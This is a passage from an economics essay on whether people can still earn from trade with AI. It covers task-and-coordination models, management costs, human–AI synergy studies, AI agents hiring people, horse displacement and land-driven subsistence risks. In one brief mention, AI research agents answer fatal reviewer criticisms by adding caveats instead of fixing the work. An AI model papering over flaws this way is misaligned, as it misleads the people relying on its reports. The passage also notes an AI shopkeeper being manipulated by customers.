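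Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once in the model. In a variant, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, the cost of one AI copy. When AI's task scores rise from 3 to 3.4 in a firm that employs both people and AI, the firm gradually replaces its specialists, and none remain once the scores reach about 3.3. When task scores stay at 4 and AI's coordination rises instead, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

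For an economy with one kind of person, the paper also derives an exact test of whether firms have any use for people. A person's value to a firm of AI systems, measured in AI copies, is:

her productivity at her best task relative to AI's + (her coordination − AI's) × ln(1 + number of copies in the firm)

Firms employ no people once the formula's value is at or below people's outside option divided by the cost of an AI copy. In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so the formula's first term is 0.5. People score 0.95 at coordination and have an outside option of 0.6. When AI scores 0.80 at coordination, the formula gives 0.64 and firms employ people. When AI scores about 0.88, it gives 0.60 and firms employ none, even though people still coordinate better than AI.

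Under this formula, a person can also have negative value to a firm. Suppose she scores 0.75 at coordination, like the coders and writers, and an AI firm's best size is 1,000 copies. The second term is then about −1.7. If AI is better than her at every task, the first term is less than 1, so her value is negative and the firm would not hire her even for free. She could still work in a separate human firm and sell what it makes. Trade between human and AI firms can therefore continue long after AI firms have stopped hiring people.

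Imas and colleagues stress that these results come from a model and are not forecasts. They consider current AI systems skilled at tasks but poor at coordination. One estimate they cite, by Toby Ord, implies that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only 40 to 60 per cent, although it leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Poor coordination would explain why demand for experienced managers is holding up, but companies have a strong incentive to improve it.

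### Ways to make managing cheaper

An AI system can do other work while the inspector does hers. If it sends her instructions, works on something else for an hour and then reads her report, it loses only the seconds spent sending and reading, plus whatever time it needs to return to the task. Human slowness is therefore a minor problem in routine work that can wait, but a serious one when other work depends on the result. Suppose that the inspector holds up a project worth 3,000 analyses that loses 0.1 per cent of its value with each hour of delay. An hour's delay then reduces the project's value by 3 analyses, which is the whole gain.

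A company could also leave the managing to a smaller AI system. If an hour on the small system costs a tenth as much as an hour on the large one, the company gives up 0.42 analyses for 15 seconds of attention instead of 4.17, and the inspector is worth hiring again. But a system able to brief and check inspectors may also be able to inspect. If the small system can do 100 inspections an hour, the company gives up only 1 analysis for each, and the gross gain from an hour of the inspector's work falls from 3 analyses to 1. At 200 inspections an hour, the gain falls to zero. Using a smaller system as the manager helps most where checking the work is much easier than doing it, which may be true of physical jobs.

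AI might also become better at deciding what to send to people. In the model in *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs 2026), AI systems try each problem first and refer the ones they can't solve to a person, who spends the same amount of time on each whether or not she solves it. Nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. Suppose that AI solves 80 problems out of 100 and refers the other 20, of which the person solves 8. She spends 40 per cent of her time productively. A better AI system solves 12 of those 20 problems itself: 2 that she used to solve and 10 that neither could solve before. It refers only the remaining 8, of which she solves 6, so she now spends 75 per cent of her time productively.

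Because compute is plentiful in this model, more AI systems can send her problems and keep her fully occupied. Her wage equals her success rate on the problems she receives, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.75 even though fewer problems require her help. If the improvement had covered only problems that she could solve, her wage would have fallen. The result also depends on her being able to solve some problems that AI can't, so it gives little reason to expect higher wages once AI is better at everything.

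AI may make trade cheaper in general. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that act for buyers and sellers to lower the costs of searching, communicating and drawing up contracts. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain in slides for a talk on this work that many of the costs of trading are labour costs, which AI could reduce radically. They also mention a counterexample, Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, in which he enjoys the errand itself.

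This could help the inspector a lot, since her own agent could find work for her and put her reports in the format the company's system reads fastest. But Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and they treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Lower transaction costs would also make it easier for companies to buy work from other AI systems. And even if managing the inspector cost nothing, an hour of her work would still add only 3 analyses.

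A company can reduce the AI time it spends managing each person by giving many people the same instructions. If the instructions take half an hour of AI time to prepare, the AI gives up 500 analyses whether one person reads them or a thousand. Divided among a thousand inspectors, that is half an analysis each, which each inspector makes up for in 10 minutes. The company must still vet each inspector and check her work individually, although it could check only a sample if missed faults do little damage.

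People can also do most of the managing themselves. Since an hour of the inspector's work saves 14.4 seconds of AI time, one second of AI time is worth about four minutes of hers. If 15 minutes of checking her own work saves the system more than 3.6 seconds, both sides can gain. Hardly any human employer would trade a worker's time for a manager's at that rate, so work for AI might look very different from work for people.

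Suppose that ten people form a team, with one supervisor and nine inspectors. They do 18 inspections an hour, which saves the company 36 analyses, but they give up the 10 analyses they could have made themselves. The gain is 26 analyses an hour, so the team is worthwhile only if managing it takes less than 94 seconds of the AI system's time each hour. The AI system has to deal only with the supervisor, but it must be able to trust her, or it will end up checking everything again.

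This is probably the best reply to the overhead problem, but it depends on the team's size. If the AI system becomes a hundred times faster at making both products and its conversation with the supervisor takes as long as before, the team needs a thousand members to make up for the time that conversation takes. Human teams that size also have their own management costs. In the example by Imas and colleagues, human firms work best with six or seven people.

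## What present-day work between people and AI shows

Researchers have measured how well people and AI systems perform together and how much time people spend checking AI's work. In a few early cases, AI systems have hired people. But no experiment seems to have measured how much of an AI's time it takes to manage a person it outperforms at everything.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Adding a person to an AI system improves the result only if the two together outperform whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They took 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They combined the results using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation,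 a measure of how much individual scores vary. A *g* of −0.5 means that people and AI together scored half a standard deviation below the better of the two alone.

| Experiments | Together, compared with the better party alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
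| People better than AI when alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI did clearly better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better on creative tasks than on decisions, perhaps because AI can fill in the routine parts of a text or picture after a person has supplied the idea. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, too few to establish that the combination beats the better of the two at them.

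Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the two together. The AI also scored 73 per cent when identifying birds, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human judgement would usually make a superintelligence's work worse.

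Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents find, screen and analyse new experiments that use generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also included AI alone, and in these the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the gap has not clearly widened, but better AI has not closed it either. The system may have made unnoticed mistakes, since its makers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

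Practice might help people work better with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people few chances to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. The studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat more synergy, though the difference is tentative. Some individual studies also find that people and AI together do better than either alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites one in which they were 89 to 96 per cent accurate when appraising research evidence together.

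Larger teams need organising as well. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best, but it also cites research in which adding AI to a team reduced coordination, communication and trust. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions and found that extra collaborators could lower a team's performance unless it had shared notes and clear rules about who approved what. The people in those sessions were simulated, so the result is only suggestive.

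A poor score in these experiments doesn't show that people have nothing to trade. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI had produced, so the AI had already done its part on every case and the person's work saved it no time. In the inspector's case, by contrast, the AI system leaves the inspections to her and spends the time on analyses.

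Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was small (*g* = 0.22) and could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. These findings are the closest the literature comes to a test of specialisation, and they tentatively support Ricardo's prediction that it brings gains.

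### Doctors and chess players

In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not reliably improve them. One reason, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also mentions, is that people discount the AI when it is right. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than both.

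The Econlib article about the weaver uses radiologists as an example of comparative advantage. AI reads the scans, and the radiologist talks to the patient, consults other doctors and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. The article argues that this division makes sense because the compute AI would use for one of the radiologist's tasks could instead be used to diagnose thousands of other scans. It doesn't measure this trade-off, though its argument depends on it. Radiologists may keep these tasks simply because they are better at them than today's AI.

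With more recent models, doctors still leave much of the AI's help unused. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of medical consultations, found that doctors improved modestly with AI but still scored below the best AI models working alone. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added every recommendation from their assistant, GPT-5.4, to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' answers or the recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. So the doctors knew something that the AI missed. The obstacle was communication, and an AI manager would face the same obstacle if people ignored half of its instructions.

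In chess, the human contribution has faded. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and chess programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They won because they were skilled at running the programs and choosing between their suggestions. The programs then became so strong that people rarely found anything to correct. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, almost every game now ends in a draw.

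A person who improves an AI system's work by catching its mistakes has a job only while the AI makes mistakes that a person can catch. But chess games in which a person and a program choose each move together provide little evidence about trade, because neither frees the other to do something else.

### What people spend on checking AI's work

Managing AI takes time even when the manager gains from it. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers carry out 246 tasks on their own projects, and randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

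METR (2026) followed this up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial finished 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones 4 per cent faster. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and METR thinks both are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI even for $50 an hour, and 30 to 50 per cent of developers held back tasks for which they wanted to use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside re-analysis, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten a lot.

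Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken them. Any study of how much effort management takes will have the same problem, because elapsed time is a poor measure of a manager's attention.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how far developers' impressions had differed from the measurements in the first trial.

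A company that produces more with AI also has more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews) at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month over the study period. AI caused only part of that rise. The paper's main estimate, which compares each developer before and after adopting AI with colleagues in the same months, is that AI multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46.

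The reviewers could not keep up:

| | Early 2025, or before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | about 2 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a person's written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

After the mandate, a pull request that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval than a similar one without the label by the same developer in the same month. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways the data don't capture. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, although this measure misses many defects.

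By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request. Ten to fifteen minutes of an engineer's time probably costs as much, so carefully reviewing a change can cost more than the AI's work on it.

Open-source projects show the same decline in human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 61 per cent had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The burden seems to depend on the setting, since He and colleagues found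 no extra rounds at their company.

Research is much harder to check than software, which a computer can test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

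While the agents worked, the researchers only fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. But grading took experts days, so the study covers only two papers. AI reviewers had raised many of the experts' criticisms during the project, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A run with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and stronger models have appeared since, but papers would not become quicker to judge just because they improved.

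These studies suggest that the cost of managing the inspector depends mainly on the kind of work she does. If a machine can check the results, a company can automate most of the checking, as the software company did. But if only an expert can judge the work, checking it may take about as long as producing it, which would cost more than the inspector's gain.

### When AI systems hire people

In nearly all of these studies, people manage AI. A few companies have tried the reverse, mostly as demonstrations.

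In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of the AI model Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Futurism, Claudius could email Andon Labs' staff to ask for physical work or restocking. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" for such a business. With newer models and tools the shop became profitable, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal mistakes and manipulation by customers continued. The early losses show how expensive a manager's bad judgement can be. The later profit doesn't show how much it cost to manage the people who stocked the shelves.

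Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco, managed by an AI called Luna, with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna interviewed and chose the two shop assistants. For a café that Andon Labs also runs with AI, an agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026). AI can therefore already do much of the work of recruiting, which is one of the fixed costs in Oi's theory. It is less clear that AI can handle daily management well. Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that Luna once failed to schedule anyone for a day.

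People also still handle part of the management. Andon Labs is the assistants' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna told Sherwood News that advisers at Andon Labs help with certain things. Counting only the seconds Luna spends messaging the staff would leave all of this out.

The website RentAHuman lets AI agents hire strangers. According to its documentation, as described in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent can search for people, post a task, accept an applicant, inspect evidence that the work is complete and release payment. These are most of the steps that contribute to management cost, and software can carry out each of them.

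The supply of workers has far exceeded demand. In February 2026 the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, while *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 tasks with places for 12,049 people. That is about 45 registered workers for each place, though many of them may never have looked for work there. If most do want work, the buyers keep most of the gain, as they did when inspectors were plentiful.

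Most of the buyers appear to be human as well. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from a search at the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the buyer, and these came from 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 were already marked "cancelled", and two similar sites were almost empty.

The listings show how buyers check on workers. About 37 per cent asked for a photograph as proof, 31 per cent for proof of identity, and 19 per cent for work or evidence on several occasions. Requests for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75 per cent of the listings with an agent or bot label and 55 per cent of those with a human label, but YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis because he chose the comparison after seeing the data. Such requirements shift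 some of the work of managing the job to workers, who have to take the photographs and reveal where they were. This saves the buyer time, but the worker's extra time and loss of privacy still reduce the total gain.

Waymo's driverless taxis can't leave if a passenger has left a door open. In early 2026, Euronews (2026) reports, Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash were testing a simpler exchange in Atlanta, in which a nearby delivery driver is alerted and comes to shut the door. One driver posted about being offered $6.25 for this, plus $5 for proof of completion, according to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open*. Fortune (2026) put the top price at $24.

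This is close to the kind of work that Grace's reasoning about ants favours, because the instruction takes a few words and a photograph or the car's own sensors can confirm the result. The pay is high for a few seconds of effort because an idle taxi earns nothing. But Waymo plans automatic doors for future vehicles. When a job pays well because an expensive machine can't run until it is done, the machine's owner has a strong reason to redesign the machine so that the job isn't needed.

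In all these cases, the AI hires people for something it cannot do, such as carrying a box or shutting a door, so the people have an absolute advantage. The cases are evidence about how cheaply AI can recruit, instruct and check people, but they do not test whether an AI system that was better at everything would still gain from hiring them.

### How to measure the net gain

A study of the net gain would have to count everything that both the people and the AI system produce. Suppose a company has one AI system and needs 300 inspections an hour. A researcher compares hours when the system works alone with hours when 100 people help, each needing 5 seconds of its attention.

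| In one hour | AI system alone | With 100 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections by the AI system | 300 | 100 |
| Inspections by people | 0 | 200 |
| AI time spent on inspections | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| AI time spent managing people | 0 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Analyses by the AI system | 400 | 661 |
| Analyses people make for themselves | 100 | 0 |
| All analyses | 500 | 661 |

The net gain is 161 analyses, or 1.61 for each hour of human work. A conventional experiment would score only the inspections, not the extra analyses, so if people missed slightly more faults than the AI system, the combination would appear to do worse. The missed faults also have to count. If each one spoils work worth 150 analyses, two faults that only the AI system would have caught are enough to turn the gain into a loss.

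The AI system would have to manage the people, and the researcher would have to log every second it spends on instructions, questions, checks and corrections, as well as any human help behind the scenes. The researcher should randomly assign whole days or sites to one arrangement or the other, because the benefit appears in a different task from the one people do. The study would need many inspectors for each AI system, since the 1.61 analyses that one person adds would be too small to detect against the normal variation in a system that makes hundreds. It would also have to last for months, since an inspector can need nearly eight weeks to recover the cost of hiring her.

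Parts of such a design already exist. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* mentions a proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for randomised trials that vary the mix of human and AI inputs and measure the joint output. *Tendem* (2026), a paper from a company that sells combined human and AI work, compares the company's service with AI agents alone and with freelancers on quality, time and price. Neither measures what else the AI could have produced in the time that people saved it.

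The researcher should add a third arrangement, in which the company spends the inspectors' pay on extra compute instead. If that produces more than the inspectors do, the gain in the table exists only because the first two arrangements held compute fixed. The answer will change as models and prices change, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of AI. METR's first trial, for example, measured tools that developers had largely replaced within a year.

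## Whether the earnings cover the cost of living

A person can gain from trade with AI and still earn too little to live on. The theorem compares her position with trade to her position without it, not to the cost of living. She can support herself if the most she can earn in a day is at least the subsistence wage, the lowest pay that covers a day's food, housing and energy. AI can change both her pay and those costs.

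While analyses sell for $1, the inspector earns at most $4 an hour, or $32 in an eight-hour day. If her necessities cost $24 a day, she has $8 left. Once cheap compute lowers the price of an analysis to 5 cents, she earns at most $1.60 a day, which covers her necessities only if they have become 93 per cent cheaper. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that wages may fall very low but prices will probably fall too, so the outcome depends on which falls faster. Anton Korinek argues in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that prices won't reach zero, since even cheap resources have a price.

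### What happened to horses

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). The decline sped up, from 44 per cent over the two decades to 1940 to 46 per cent in the 1940s and 57 per cent in the next eight years. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

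Earlier machines had done horses little harm. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not reduce the overall demand for horses, because people shipped far more goods. Railways displaced the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran daily in early 1830 and only one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

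The same essay uses an invented example to explain why comparative advantage did not save horses from the tractor. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles instead of ploughing it. If that hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

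Csorba's figures suggest that real horses were in this position. In 1956 horses still pulled the machines on about 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but on only 2 per cent of the land sown with grain drills. Horses were still used for light work, partly because farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco could not afford a tractor. But two-thirds of the farms that used horses worked them for fewer than ten days that year, while the horses needed feed every day.

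Hay halved in price between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper food didn't save horses either. An author comment below *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. Noah Smith likewise argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that urban land for stables and the human effort of looking after horses became too expensive.

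Horses also took up a lot of farmland. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that between 1880 and 1920, working animals ate the crops from about 27 per cent of the land Americans harvested. A farmer who bought a tractor could use that land for something else.

In 1940, slaughterhouses took 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. By 1956 they took nearly half, mostly for dog and cat food. By 2007 the United States again had about ten million horses (Kilby 2007, *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*), but most of the jobs left for them, such as racing and pony rides, are ones that only a horse can do.

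### How people differ from horses

A horse's owner paid for its keep, took its earnings and could stop breeding horses when they were no longer profitable. People own themselves, and many also own homes, savings or shares. They vote, so they can make governments protect them. They also buy goods and labor from one another, which horses did not.

People can also change jobs more easily than horses can. Steckel and White report that the number of Americans working on farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled. The tractor displaced farm workers as well as horses, but the workers found other jobs.

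The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok builds his case for human wages on such differences. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), he points out that workers have received between 50 and 60 per cent of national income for at least 200 years, although machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. When readers asked about horses, Tabarrok (2025) replied in *What About The Horses?* with three arguments:

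- AI is an imperfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would replace the same number of people in every job. The AI system in the running example replaces 1,000 people at analyses but only 250 at inspections, so there is room to specialise. Tabarrok thinks engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything.
- Technology and capital make people more productive. Food has become much cheaper, but farmers still earn a living because each of them grows so much more. A horse can't drive a tractor.
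- People own the AI systems and will spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make or do. Google saves everyone a lot of work, but people spend the savings on restaurants and health care.

The first argument does not fit the history of horses well. Horses lasted longer in planting than in drilling grain, which would not have happened if engines had been equally superior at every job. So horses seem to have been imperfect substitutes for engines too, and their numbers still fell by 87 per cent. The second and third arguments are stronger, but they depend on what technology does for human workers and on what rich people choose to buy.

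Critics reply that even if comparative advantage means a person always has something useful to do, the work may pay less than the price of food. Hundreds of millions of people today are free to trade and still cannot afford a healthy diet.

Tabarrok accepts the logic. He calls his own case plausible and supported by history, but "not a mathematical deduction", and describes two ways it could fail. Robots of roughly human ability might take many jobs without adding much to growth, or people might spend most of their income on something only AI can supply, such as status goods in a virtual world. He therefore disagrees with the critics mainly about how capable and how cheap AI will become.

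### A zone without AGI

If the owners of AI don't want to buy people's work, people could go on working for one another as they did before. Restrepo turns this idea into a proof that total wages cannot fall. Wages have a ceiling in his model, but he argues that they also have a floor:

1. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces things in the old way. Each of them produces, on average, as much as the average wage before AGI.
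2. The rest of the economy loses their work, which is worth the average wage after AGI.
3. A competitive market already arranges work so that total output is as large as possible, so the move cannot increase it.
4. The average wage after AGI must therefore be at least as high as before.

For example, if workers earned $100 a day before AGI and only $60 afterwards, moving a thousand of them into the zone would raise total output by $40,000 a day. In a competitive market, someone would capture that gain.

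The proof covers the average wage, so some workers can still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The people in a real zone would also need fields, houses and electricity. If an AI operator will pay more for a field than these people can earn by farming it, the owner will rent it to the operator. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in this case, because the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for the resources it uses.

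He replies that AGI may also expand the supply of land and energy, for instance by making it cheaper to build power stations. Even if it doesn't, he argues, total income from everything except compute, including rents as well as wages, would still rise. People own the land as well as their labour, he writes, so AGI cannot make them worse off collectively.

The second reply is correct for people who own enough land to live on. They can ignore AI, and the zone protects them as Restrepo says. But most of the people who would need the zone are not landowners, and a rise in rents does not make tenants richer, even if humanity as a whole owns the land.

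### When the price of land rises faster than the wage

A higher wage might still not cover the inspector's cost of living. Suppose the AI system becomes twice as good at analyses, making 2,000 an hour, but no better at inspections. It now gives up four analyses for each inspection. If analyses still sell for $1, she can earn up to $8 an hour instead of $4. AI also makes most manufactured goods much cheaper. But AI operators want land for data centres and solar panels, and they bid up the rent on the land used for her housing and food.

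| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her earnings for eight hours | $32 | $64 |
| Land for her food and housing | $10 | $60 |
| Energy | $4 | $12 |
| Everything else she needs | $10 | $2 |
| Total cost of living | $24 | $74 |
| Left over | $8 | −$10 |

Her wage has doubled, and she still gains from trade because she could make only eight analyses a day on her own, but her wage no longer covers the cost of living. If the other prices stay as they are in the table, it covers her costs after a fivefold increase in the cost of land but not after a sixfold one.

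Smith accepts that something like this could happen. Only AI is limited by compute, but people and AI both need energy. If owners can make more compute just by using more energy, he writes, they may bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel, electricity or even food. He gives two precedents in which markets gave resources to richer buyers far away. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

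In his 2026 introduction, Smith says the real economic danger of AI is that it will take the land and energy people need, rather than their jobs. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting the resources AI can use or by taxing its owners. If a law kept AI operators from bidding for the inspector's land, the land would still cost $10 a day and she would have $40 left over. A tax would leave the land at $60, but the revenue could cover the $10 a day she lacks.

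### Models in which wages fall below subsistence

In *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) models how machines could lower wages. He assumes that machines can eventually replace a worker in any job, that investors build machine workers for as long as doing so is profitable, that interest rates stay steady, and that computer prices keep halving every two years, as they did when he wrote. Competition then makes a machine worker's earnings fall as fast as the price of the computer it runs on, and a person who does the same work earns the same. At that rate, a wage of $32 a day falls to $1 in ten years.

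Hanson finds that wages can fall below human subsistence if machines cost less to maintain than people do. Wages rise for a long time first, because machines that do only some jobs make the remaining human work more valuable. With cautious figures, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent while wages fall. But if owners of capital want some services only from people, and those services keep a 5 per cent share of output, wages rise with the economy.

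Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI article on subsistence wages, adds land to the model described earlier:

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (including AGI), *K* is capital and *W* is land, which is fixed in supply. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *s*, wages change by a factor of *s*^(−*c*).

Suppose land receives a tenth of all income, so *c* is 0.1. If labour and capital grow a millionfold, wages fall only to a quarter of their old level, but the rent on each piece of land rises about 250,000 times, so a day's work pays for a millionth as much land as before. Better technology can restore the wage, but in this formula it raises rents by the same proportion. It helps workers afford the land they need only if it reduces how much they need, for example by increasing crop yields. This weakens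 Tabarrok's second argument, because a worker can become far more productive through technology and still be unable to pay for a field.

Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, but he thinks progress must eventually slow. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AGI means lower wages. Before machines could replace people, starvation put a floor under wages because deaths made labour scarcer. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running an AGI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He did not calculate these probabilities from the formula.

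AI is still far from adding labour on that scale. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the most advanced models, or billions with efficient open ones. Today's agents also can't do everything a worker does.

The prediction depends heavily on assuming that AGI is a perfect substitute for people. Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that wages can be high even when the economy could run without workers. One example is output = *K* + √(*K* × *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is human labour only. If capital per worker rises from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from 5 to 50, although labour's share of income falls from 4.5 per cent to 0.5. In the discussion of Trammell's post, Barnett says their conclusions are compatible. Another participant argues that wages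 could also fall if owners move enough capital out of equipment that helps workers and into uses that don't need them.

In a small model in the comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, owners divide their capital between people's tools and robots. With standard values, wages fall unless people's tools improve at least a third as fast as the robots. If robots improve by 10 per cent a year and people's tools by 1.5 per cent, wages fall by about 2.5 per cent a year.

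### Low wages and high incomes

None of these models implies that people must be poor, because wages are only one kind of income. If the inspector owns the land that houses and feeds her, she pays only $14 a day for energy and everything else. She now has $50 left over, compared with $18 before the land boom.

Hanson makes the same point about capital. If people keep a constant fraction of it, their incomes can rise rapidly while wages collapse. *What the Future Holds*, an account of a conversation with him, describes a future where people live well above subsistence among many more machines that earn only enough to cover their upkeep. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) also expects wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while most people become much better off through investments and other income. Its authors have an interest in this view because they run Mechanize,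 a company that aims to automate work, but the arithmetic is sound.

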